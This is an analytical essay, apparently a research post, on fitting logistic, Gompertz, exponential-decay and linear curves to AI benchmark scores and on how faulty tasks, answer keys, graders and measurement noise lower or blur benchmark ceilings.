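The ranking of the curves at 90 percent also depends on how their error is measured. Frontier scores move in jumps, because they change only when a developer releases a better model. In Epoch AI's comparison of developers' claims with its own tests, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest score was Grok 4's 87 percent. Gemini 3 Pro then scored above 90. For its release date, the logistic predicted 94.0 percent, exponential decay 89.1 and the straight line an impossible 105. Epoch AI's score for the model was 93 percent, so the logistic was off by one point and exponential decay by about four. The logistic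 is also closer to the 91.9 percent reported in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

Earlier scores are another reason to distrust the exponential-decay forecast. Extended back to March 14, 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, its curve gives a score of 3 percent, far below what guessing would earn. The logistic gives 32 percent, and Epoch AI lists GPT-4's actual score as 36 percent. Anyone choosing between the two curves in December 2024 could have made this comparison and would have had good reason to prefer the logistic, but its forecast of when scores would reach 90 percent turned out to be less accurate than the exponential-decay forecast.

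*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 essay that plotted scores against model loss and compute, predicted that straight lines would reach scores above 90 percent too soon, as the line did here. It treated S-curves as the better central guess but considered them more likely to predict scores that were too low than too high, because scores might follow a straight line until 80 or 90 percent. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve's predictions were slightly high instead.

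### How much the inputs matter

The test used one pair of scores, and other reasonable pairs give very different answers. On September 12, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 and reported a score of 77.3 percent, three months before the release date that Epoch AI uses. Stanford HAI counts o3's higher score of 87.7 percent for late 2024, but Epoch AI dates that model's release to April 16, 2025. A forecaster could also have made the calculation in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Epoch AI's table with 56 percent.

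The first score is GPT-4 Turbo's 43 percent in every row below. The true date was November 2025.

| Second score | Logistic date for 90 percent | Exponential-decay date for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56 percent, June 2024 | March 2026 | January 2028 |
| o1, 77.3 percent, September 2024 (announcement) | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| o1, 77 percent, December 2024 (release) | July 2025 | December 2025 |
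| o3, 87.7 percent, December 2024 (announcement) | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| o3, 87.7 percent, April 2025 (release) | June 2025 | June 2025 |

The dates predicted by the logistic curve span 14 months, and those predicted by exponential decay span almost three years. Dating o1 by its announcement instead of its release shifts the logistic prediction by five months, as much as switching from the logistic to exponential decay does. With either date for o3, both curves predict the high score at least four months too early, because the frontier score barely rose for the rest of the spring and summer.

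The first row is the only one in which the logistic curve predicted too late a date. Both of its scores predate the reasoning models of September 2024, so no curve fitted in June 2024 could have reflected the faster progress that followed. Exponential decay did worst in that row, with a date more than two years late, because progress on that curve always slows, and it therefore projected even slower gains after the slow climb from 43 to 56 percent.

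The predicted dates also depend on the assumed ceiling. The best GPQA Diamond score on Epoch AI's site is now 97 percent. If that is the true ceiling, the logistic fitted to the original pair of scores predicts August 2025, about three months early, and exponential decay predicts February 2026, about three months late.

A single test like this can show that a curve is badly wrong, as it does for the straight line, which passed 100 percent before the real score had passed 90. It can also show how far the choice of curve moves the date, which was seven months for a target of 90 percent. It cannot show which flattening curve is best in general, because the best one changes with the target score, the ceiling, the choice of model and whether we compare dates or scores. Repeating the test on ten benchmarks would help less than it seems, since the same few models set the records on most of them,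 and a jump like the one in September 2024 would affect many of the results at once.

### Which forecasts depend on the curve

In the first example, the score reaches 80 percent after 1.55 to 2.21 years, depending on which of the eight combinations of curve and ceiling is used. That difference of eight months may not matter much to someone planning a replacement benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a forecaster in December 2024 would have predicted 80 percent within the same four weeks under all three curves. But for 99 percent, the same two scores gave December 2026 under the logistic and October 2028 under exponential decay. With a ceiling of 97 percent, they gave no date because the score never reaches 99.

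When scores are already in the middle of the range, the predicted date for reaching 80 percent therefore depends fairly little on the choice of curve and ceiling. The predicted date for 99 percent from the same data depends largely on that choice, so the curve and ceiling should appear next to the date. The same applies to published extrapolations, such as the one for RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research tasks) that a later section examines.

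The forecast date for a score of 80 percent depends more on the choice of curve when scores are still low. If a score has risen from 5 to 10 percent in a year, the logistic reaches 80 percent 5.8 years after the 5 percent score, the Gompertz after 9.9 years, the straight line after 15 and exponential decay after 28.8. Exponential decay is a poor choice at such low scores because it has no slow start. The logistic and the Gompertz both have one, but their dates are still about four years apart.

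## Where is the ceiling, if not at 100 percent?

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. Early reviewers had found errors in only about 5 percent. On most of the old version, a solver who got every sound problem right was guaranteed a score of only about 57 percent. Auditors of other benchmarks have also found many faults, but their definitions of a fault differ widely, and not every fault lowers the ceiling.

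### How a faulty task lowers the ceiling

Ambiguous questions and overly specific tests lower the ceiling too, as wrong answer keys do. If a question is ambiguous, a solver who picks a reasonable reading that the author didn't intend gets no credit. On coding benchmarks, a working program may fail because the tests call a function by a name that wasn't in the instructions.

Other faults make a task too easy. If the tests check only half of a requested feature, a half-finished program passes, and so does a complete one. Such faults raise the scores of weaker models but don't change the ceiling.

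Let e be the share of tasks that are faulty, and m the share of those faulty tasks on which a solver who gets every sound task right still earns credit. Then

ceiling = (1 − e) + e × m

If 10 percent of tasks are faulty (e = 10 percent), the ceiling is 90 percent for a solver that never earns credit on a faulty task, and 93 percent for one that earns credit on three in ten of them (m = 30 percent). Since m can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the ceiling is between 1 − e and 1. Auditors usually publish e but not m, so an audit gives a forecaster a range of possible ceilings.

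There are ordinary reasons for m to be above zero. A solver may happen to choose the reading the author intended, or make the same mistake as the author. The answer key may also have been in the solver's training data.

### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath's problems take specialists hours or days to solve. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the benchmark, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. They considered this comparable to ImageNet's error rate. No model could then solve more than 2 percent of the problems, so a ceiling of 95 percent, or even 60 percent, would have had little effect on scores.

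By October 2025, the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29 percent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, at least once. GPT-5 alone solved 46 percent at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added fewer new problems than the last. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

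From these results, Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs of all the models would leave at least 30 percent of the problems unsolved. It had estimated an error rate of 7 percent when it released the benchmark, and it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems. To be cautious, it assumed that 10 percent had errors and concluded that the other 20 percent were probably too hard for the models at the time.

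On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced a much higher estimate on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Version 2 came out a month later. According to Epoch AI's changelog, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest set. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, and left 338 in the benchmark.

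A random sample is a sound way to estimate an error rate, so the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors. When checking an answer from scratch takes days, a reviewer who follows the author's solution instead can easily overlook the same mistake. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, so Epoch AI could easily get a second answer to compare with each answer key.

The correction also changes how to interpret the October 2025 results. About 43 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 are faulty, more than the 30 percent that Epoch AI had put out of reach. Many of the problems that GPT-5 failed repeatedly may have had answer keys that no correct answer would match. The 57 percent that models had solved is almost exactly the share of sound problems. Either the models of 2025 had together solved every sound problem, or they had earned credit on some faulty ones. The second seems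 more likely, and would mean that m was above zero.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on version 2 are higher across the board, but models rank similarly. Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. If it had solved the sound problems in the old Tiers 1–3 at the same rate and received no credit for the flawed ones, it would have scored about 50 percent. Anyone who assumed a ceiling near 100 percent would have thought the benchmark was about half solved.

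### What a forecaster with a ceiling of 95 percent would have concluded

Many old scores exist only for version 1, so Epoch AI rescales them before using them in its capabilities index. It divides each score by the share of problems without errors, using error rates of 43 percent for Tiers 1–3 and 40 percent for Tier 4. A score of 40 percent on the old Tiers 1–3 becomes 40/57, or about 70 percent of what was attainable. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 31.3 percent from the end of 2025 becomes 52 percent.

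This rescaling puts the ceiling at 1 − e, which assumes that no model earns credit on a faulty problem. If solvers could match the answer key on a fifth of the faulty problems, the ceiling would be nearly 66 percent, and a score of 40 would be 61 percent of what was attainable. That is still far above the 42 percent that a forecaster would get by accepting the early error estimate and assuming a ceiling of 95.

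Suppose the frontier score on the old Tiers 1–3 had risen from 20 to 40 percent in a year, and the forecaster fitted a logistic curve. The next table gives the waiting time in years from the score of 40 percent. The last column assumes the corrected problems are as hard as the sound ones, so 40 percent on the old version corresponds to 70 percent on the new one.

| Target score | Forecast with a ceiling of 95 | Old version, true ceiling of 57 | Corrected version, ceiling of 100 |
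|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.42 | 0.75 | Already passed |
| 80 percent | 1.99 | Never | 0.36 |
| 90 percent | 3.20 | Never | 0.91 |

The forecast of 80 percent in two years would have been too optimistic for the old version, where scores would have stalled below 57. With several models bunched in the low 50s, the benchmark would have looked stagnant when it was saturated. The forecast would also have been too pessimistic about mathematical ability, by more than a year and a half.

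In October 2025 Epoch AI cited its own projection that a model would reach 70 percent on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. On the version that existed then, even a model that solved every sound problem would have needed credit on about 30 percent of the faulty ones to reach that score. Claude Fable 5 passed 70 percent before the end of June, but on the corrected version.

### Humanity's Last Exam

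*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Subject experts judged whether each question was clear and solvable and whether its answer was correct. As a further check, several models attempted the questions eight times each. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. It could not settle the remaining 689, which it published as an "uncertain" set.

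The faulty share of the exam could be smaller than 73 percent, because the team accepted a question only if it found positive evidence that the question was sound. "Uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the expertise or references to decide. The team also counted errors in the reference solution, the worked explanation that comes with each answer. These errors don't affect scores, because graders look only at the final answer.

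The score gains give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Models gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer the team changed, and an average of 7 to 10 points across all the text-only questions. The ratio of these gains implies that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the test, which puts 1 − e at roughly 74 percent. If every uncertain question were also faulty, 1 − e would be about 46 percent.

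Models scored between 8 and 20 percent on the faulty questions under the original wording and keys, compared with 43 to 52 percent after the revision. Some of this credit is unsurprising, since a question with a garbled formula can still have a correct key and an intended meaning that models can work out. These scores show that the ceiling was higher than 1 − e, but not by how much, because the models were far from perfect solvers.

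The order of the seven models with published scores did not change. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4 to 48.2 percent, and GPT-5.2 stayed third, rising from 33.4 to 43.3.

Models helped to propose the corrections, though experts made the final decisions. If the experts leaned on those proposals, some new keys may agree with the models only because models suggested them, which would inflate the gains. The auditors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about the same as its rivals.

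### Olympiad problems and the judge that grades them

Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems from mathematics olympiads and similar contests, and the best models score around 85 percent on it. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem statement twice. They edited 647 problems (14.6 percent) and tagged 247 (5.6 percent) as unfit for automatic grading.

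The smaller figure is more useful for estimating the ceiling, because many of the edits only repaired formatting. An answer key can't properly grade the tagged problems. For example, 61 depended on an image, which was usually missing, and 115 asked for a proof although the key held only a short final answer. Another 54 asked for an estimate, which the original contest scored by its closeness to the true value. GPT-5 gave one estimate that would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the contest, but the grader marked it wrong.

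The audit did not check the reference answers, but a comparison of two judges exposed errors in some of them. Omni-MATH uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference answer. Ballon and colleagues compared this judge with a stronger one, GPT-5 mini, on the problems that remained after they set aside the tagged ones. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to errors in the dataset, including 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. At that rate, the 338 disagreements would contain about 47 dataset errors, or 1.1 percent of the remaining problems. The true figure is probably higher, because the comparison missed cases where a faulty reference answer led both judges to mark a correct answer wrong.

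Excluding dataset errors, the original judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the sampled disagreements, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. On the hardest quarter of the problems, it gave one model a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini gave it. A judge that rejects correct answers lowers the attainable score just as a wrong answer key does. The ceiling therefore depends on both the tasks and the judge, so replacing the judge can change it.

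### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI and OpenAI both audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, and reached quite different error rates. Epoch AI's review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), started from the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard could solve. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly strict tests. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6 percent of the benchmark is invalid. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raises the estimate to 10 percent.

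Brand and Denain were deliberately strict. They counted one task as invalid because its description mentions a failure with negative hours while its tests also check negative minutes, although a careful programmer might well have handled both. They put the overall error rate between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that range but now labels the benchmark "flawed".

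Eight months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent), which make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features missing from the description, often because the original programmer had fixed several bugs at once and the description covered only one.

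The two audits looked for similar faults, but OpenAI inspected more tasks and found a higher fault rate. Both concentrated on tasks that models fail. This makes sense for estimating a ceiling, because a fault in a task that models reliably pass doesn't lower their scores. It also means that neither figure covers tests that are too lenient.

By OpenAI's count, the ceiling, 1 − e, was 83.6 percent, less than 3 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9 percent. A forecaster who trusted the 2025 audit would have put the ceiling between 90 and 95 percent, 9 to 14 points above that score.

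Technical failures can lower the ceiling further. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for instance because their tests need network access. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in other evaluators' setups. Counting all 16 as failures would have lowered the highest possible score by 3.2 points.

The ceiling also depends on the grader. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) replaced the automated tests with review by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written reference patches, all of which pass the tests. These patches come from changes that the projects had once accepted, so some of the rejections must reflect variation in maintainers' judgements. METR divides models' acceptance rates by 68 percent to allow for this. The figure is a human baseline,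 not a strict ceiling, because maintainers could accept a model's patch where they had rejected the human one.

### How scores pass an apparent ceiling

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, which puts 1 − e at about 70 percent. Yet the best pass rate had already risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

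Lenient tests explain part of the excess. They were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks according to OpenAI's automated review, and in 9.4 percent according to its human reviewers. If these tasks are not counted as faulty, the faulty share falls from 27.4 to 23.3 percent by the automated count and from 34.1 to 24.7 percent by the human one. A model that solved every sound task and every task with lenient tests would then score 75 to 77 percent. To score 80.3 percent, the leading model must also have passed at least another 4 to 5 percent of the benchmark's tasks despite faults such as overly strict tests or missing instructions.

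Memorisation is one way to do this. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorised from the benchmark. Each model reproduced the human solution or the task description word for word on some tasks.

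If those 31 tasks were all among the 82 faulty ones, m was at least 38 percent for GPT-5.2, and its ceiling was close to 90 percent instead of 83.6. One problem in Omni-MATH asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular contest in November 2023. GPT-5 gave the right answer, even though the problem can't be solved without the question sheets.

Scores can also pass an apparent ceiling because someone corrects the benchmark's answer key. Part of any jump in the score then comes from the new key, and a forecaster who joins the old and new scores into one series will mistake that part for progress. Forecasters can avoid this by running old models again on the new version, or by rescaling their old scores as Epoch AI does.

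If the forecaster sets the ceiling too low, say at 70 percent, and a model scores 80.3 percent, the remaining error is negative and the logit is undefined.

### When the model was right and the key was wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists, drawn from current research in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

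The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems. In each of these cases, the specialist found a subtle error in the original solution, and the model's answer was right after the correction. With only 50 problems, each wrong key would have lowered the score by two percentage points. If nobody had checked, the benchmark would have appeared to level off well below 98 percent.

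Checking only the questions a model appears to get wrong misses any faulty answer key that the model matched. On this benchmark, the check probably misses few faulty keys, because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers and a wrong answer would rarely match a wrong key by chance. It would miss more on multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few possible wrong answers.

The one remaining unsolved problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. None of the five models tested solved it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution stretches the terms of the question, but they kept the problem because researchers also have to work with slightly imprecise data. If the problem is fair, the ceiling is 100 percent and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, has one problem left to solve, but if it isn't, the model may already be at the ceiling.

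## Can the data show which curve is right?

Suppose the frontier score on a new benchmark is 5 percent today and 20 percent two steps later, where a step might be six months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent passes through both scores, and so does one with a ceiling of 50 percent. The next table gives the scores on both curves.

| Step | Ceiling of 100 (percent) | Ceiling of 50 (percent) | Gap (points) |
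|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 54.3 | 40.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 72.1 | 45.4 | 26.8 |

Telling the curves apart at step 1 would take a test of more than 20,000 questions, because the standard error of the score would have to be about 0.2 points, half the gap between the curves. On a 200-question test, the standard error at this level is over 2 points. By step 4 the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lower one has then covered 80 percent of its range, so there is little left to forecast.

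### Fits made before the midpoint

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve grows almost exponentially, so early scores depend on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites a sensitivity analysis of a growth model in which this reverses after the inflection point, so that later data give a good estimate of the ceiling but a poor one of the growth rate.

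They also construct curves on which early data contain no information about the ceiling. These curves grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that, so even unlimited, perfect measurements of the exponential stretch would fit any higher ceiling. Something similar can happen when a population has distinct groups. In two of their simulated epidemics, a tenth of the people differ from the rest in immunity or incubation period. The two epidemics have quite different settings, but their case counts match for 18 days before diverging. A benchmark with a few easy tasks and many hard ones could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

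To measure the problem, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic with a true ceiling of 1 and sampled five points before its midpoint, with random errors of 0.05. On a benchmark with a ceiling of 100 percent, these points would be scores of about 1, 2, 5, 12 and 27 percent, each typically off by 5 points. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88. When the researchers supplied the true growth rate, the estimate averaged 1.04.

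Those averages make the method look better than it is. The researchers used Bayesian estimation, which starts from an assumption about which values are likely, and they treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, the true answer, so an estimate made without any data would have been exactly right. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

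Collecting more early scores helps less than waiting for later ones. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that fits to points on the left side of the curve may fail or have very wide errors. Adding points did not affect whether the fitting method converged, but it narrowed the errors when the method did converge. A few points spread along the whole curve worked better than many at one end.

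The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drew on more than 15,000 logistic fits of his own and concluded that fitting programs are "generally biased toward a low ceiling". Noise makes the bias worse because it lets the program flatten the curve earlier. Sandberg and colleagues describe a related tendency for early estimates of the ceiling to be about twice the current level. On a benchmark where the best model scores 40 percent, the estimated ceiling would be around 80 percent.

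Modis tries to compensate by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. He still underestimated the number of American Nobel laureates by 18 percent over ten years.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to estimate how far a fitted curve can be from the true one. By their rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis later gave 95 percent confidence for much the same case. For a benchmark with a true ceiling of 95 percent, a 20 percent error in either direction allows fitted ceilings from 76 to 114 percent, so a forecaster could not tell whether scores would ever reach 80 percent.

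### Three curves on five benchmarks

The comparison by Krakauer of logistic, Gompertz and straight-line fits ranks them by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores are under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2, so a more flexible curve gets a lower AIC only if its better fit outweighs that increase. Krakauer's logistic and Gompertz curves have four parameters each and the line has two, so parameters add 4 more to the AIC of each curve than to that of the line.

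| Benchmark | Frontier scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Asymptote of the winning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94 percent |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | None (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | None (line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104 percent (impossible) |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92 percent |

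Only differences within a row are meaningful. If two curves differ by Δ, the data support the better one exp(Δ/2) times as strongly, after the penalty for parameters. On MMLU, the logistic leads the Gompertz by 0.2 and the line by 1.1, so the data support it 1.1 times as strongly as the Gompertz and 1.7 times as strongly as the line. These ratios are too small to justify choosing a curve. The only decisive differences are on MATH, where the line leads by 7.5 (a factor of about 40), and on GPQA Diamond, where it trails by 12.9 (a factor of more than 600).

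The line's decisive win on MATH is also the least useful for forecasting. MATH scores across all the models in Krakauer's data rose by 34 points a year, and at that slope a line that has reached 99 percent passes 100 within two weeks. AIC measures how well a curve describes existing scores, and a line can describe rising scores well until the month they stop rising.

With so few points, these comparisons favor the flattening curves too much. Statisticians usually add a correction for small samples, 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k now includes the noise level as a parameter. On MMLU, it adds 60 to the logistic and Gompertz and 8 to the line. With this correction, the straight line ranks first on all five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, by margins of 35.6 to 46.7. But seven or eight scores are too few to estimate four parameters, so this result is no reason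 to believe that the scores follow a straight line. Krakauer describes results from samples this small as provisional.

The criterion also assumes that the points' errors are independent. Frontier scores break that assumption, because one lucky record raises the score that every later record must beat. Even when the errors are independent, the wrong curve can fit well. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known growth curves and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which curve had produced the data.

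The 92 percent asymptote for GPQA Diamond was several points too low. On the final list from Vals AI, 17 models score above 92 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0 percent for that model and between 92.6 and 95.3 percent for five others. Krakauer's data run to December 2025 and include Gemini 3 Pro, for which Google had reported 91.9 percent. The fitted curve therefore probably levelled off less than a point from the best score in the data, which is what Modis's bias would produce.

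### Four leaderboards that seemed to stop below 80 percent

In November 2025 a commenter on an internet forum fitted logistic and Gaussian cumulative curves to the scores on four leaderboards and let the ceiling vary. Every fitted ceiling was below 80 percent. The commenter had hoped to estimate the share of tasks that no model could solve, but found a share above 20 percent implausibly high. A slowdown in progress seemed the better explanation, since it would lower the fitted ceilings.

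Curve fitting tends to underestimate the ceiling when it is a free parameter, even if progress is steady and every task is sound. A low fitted asymptote therefore doesn't by itself show that progress is slowing or that tasks are flawed. Four leaderboards that mostly rank the same models also don't provide four independent pieces of evidence.

An Anthropic model later scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which the commenter also discussed. That rules out an asymptote below 80 percent for the score. The result is weaker evidence of coding ability, because a model with that score must have passed well over half of the tasks in which OpenAI's auditors had found serious faults, and it may have done so from memory.

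The commenter proposed detecting a slowdown by fitting a Gaussian cumulative curve to the first part of the climb and checking whether later scores fall below it. The signal from one benchmark would be weak, so the test would combine several. But the test needs a known ceiling, because assuming too high a ceiling produces the same shortfall as a real slowdown.

### Noise near the ceiling

Late data give the best estimate of the ceiling, but noise in them also shifts forecast dates more, as the earlier examples showed. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p(1 − p) converts it to logits. The next table does this for a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. The last column assumes that the logit rises by 1.8 a year, close to the slope of the logistic fitted to GPQA Diamond earlier.

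| Score (percent) | Standard error (points) | Standard error (logit) | Equivalent time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 98 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 3.4 |

As a score rises, its noise shrinks in points but grows when converted to logits or months. At a score of 95 percent, a standard error of 1.5 points corresponds to about two months either way on the curve, or about four months at 95 percent confidence. If the true ceiling is 97 percent instead of 100, the same 1.5 points correspond to more than five months, because the score is only 2 points below the ceiling.

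This noise is enough to hide the difference between the main curves. The logistic and exponential-decay examples given earlier, which both started at 50 percent, reach 98.2 and 96.9 percent after four years. On 198 questions, that gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and it never gets much wider relative to the noise. A benchmark would need about 550 questions for a single score at that date to separate the two curves by two standard errors.

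The formula overstates the noise for some purposes. It treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which is right if the score is meant to measure scientific knowledge in general. For forecasting the score on these particular questions, only variation between runs matters. Suppose a model always misses five questions, gets ten others right half the time, and always answers the rest correctly. It averages 94.9 percent, and its runs typically vary by 0.8 points, about half what the formula gives. Averaging over repeated runs, as Epoch AI does, reduces this variation further.

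Using the frontier score adds an upward bias. If ten models each behave like the one just described and each gets one run, the best of the ten will score about 96.2 percent on average. That is 1.2 points above each model's long-run average, a gap equal to about two months of progress on the logit scale. The next real improvement may be too small to beat this record, in which case the false jump is followed by a false plateau. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, each score is the maximum over all reasoning effort settings. Some of the gain from picking the best setting is real, since more effort can produce better answers, and some is luck.

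Differences in test setup can also change the shape of the curve. OpenAI announced o1 with a score of 77.3 percent on GPQA Diamond and now lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6 percent. Vals AI lists the same two models at 73.2 and 95.2 percent. With a floor of 25 and a ceiling of 100, the logit rises by 1.7 between the two models on OpenAI's figures and by 2.1 on Vals AI's, about a fifth more. Near the top, OpenAI ranks Gemini 3.8 Flash above GPT-5.6 Sol, while Vals AI ranks it below. A forecaster who switches sources partway through a series changes the slope even if no model has improved.

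METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimates have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models saturate its tasks. When METR corrected a modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Fixing the ceiling in advance removes the parameter that early scores determine worst. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did this in 2020, using S-curves that all ran from 0 to 100 percent after rescaling. It had results from eight model sizes, with too few points past the bend to locate it. An audit can provide a better estimate of the ceiling, or at least a range. In the example that opened this section, an audit that put the ceiling between 90 and 100 percent would narrow the logistic forecast for step 5 from 45–72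 percent to 68–72 percent.

The benefit depends on the quality of the audit, and FrontierMath's early reviewers missed most of its errors. Even a correct ceiling doesn't determine which curve to use. A Gompertz curve and a logistic curve can both have a ceiling of 100 percent and pass through 5 and 20 percent, but at step 5 the Gompertz curve reaches 53 percent and the logistic reaches 72. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the data pass a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only when independent evidence establishes the ceiling, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

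Pooling benchmarks helps estimate the growth rate. A new benchmark may have only three frontier scores, while an index such as the ECI uses dozens of benchmarks to estimate how fast frontier capability is rising. A forecaster can take the growth rate from the index and use the new scores only to place the benchmark on the index's scale and estimate its slope.

Pooled estimates are still imprecise for the newest models. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3 ECI points, with a range from 153.5 to 163.9. At 14 points a year, the width of that range equals about nine months of progress. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it, perhaps because scores near the ceiling of many benchmarks establish a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum.

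Pooling also assumes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, which may be getting less true. Krakauer found that a single general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among those released from April to September 2024. Each group had only seven models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but developers' growing specialisation in reasoning or code would lower this share.

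When several curves remain plausible, a forecaster can average over them. Weights based on AIC would be about 40 percent for the logistic, 36 for the Gompertz and 23 for the line on MMLU. These weights reflect only past fit, so they are weak evidence of which curve is right in the last few points below the ceiling, where a forecaster should give the line no weight. The forecaster also can't average the dates when the curves reach a target if one of them never reaches it. In the opening example, the logistic with a ceiling of 100 percent reaches 80 after 5.6 steps, but the one with a ceiling of 50 never does. It makes more sense to average the curves' chances of reaching 80 percent by a given date.

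The most direct test is to hide the latest scores, fit each curve to the earlier ones and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Hiding scores at random would be a weaker test because most of them would lie between known neighbours, where all the curves agree. In the opening example, hiding step 1 would separate the two ceilings by 0.4 points, while hiding step 5 would separate them by 27.

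Short records limit this test too. Hiding the last three of GPQA Diamond's eight frontier scores in Krakauer's data would leave five points to fit a curve with four parameters. The forecaster would have to fix the floor and ceiling first, which leaves the logistic and the Gompertz with two parameters each. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates shows whether one curve consistently predicts the hidden scores better or only suited the pace of progress in a particular year.

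## How have forecasts based on these curves fared?

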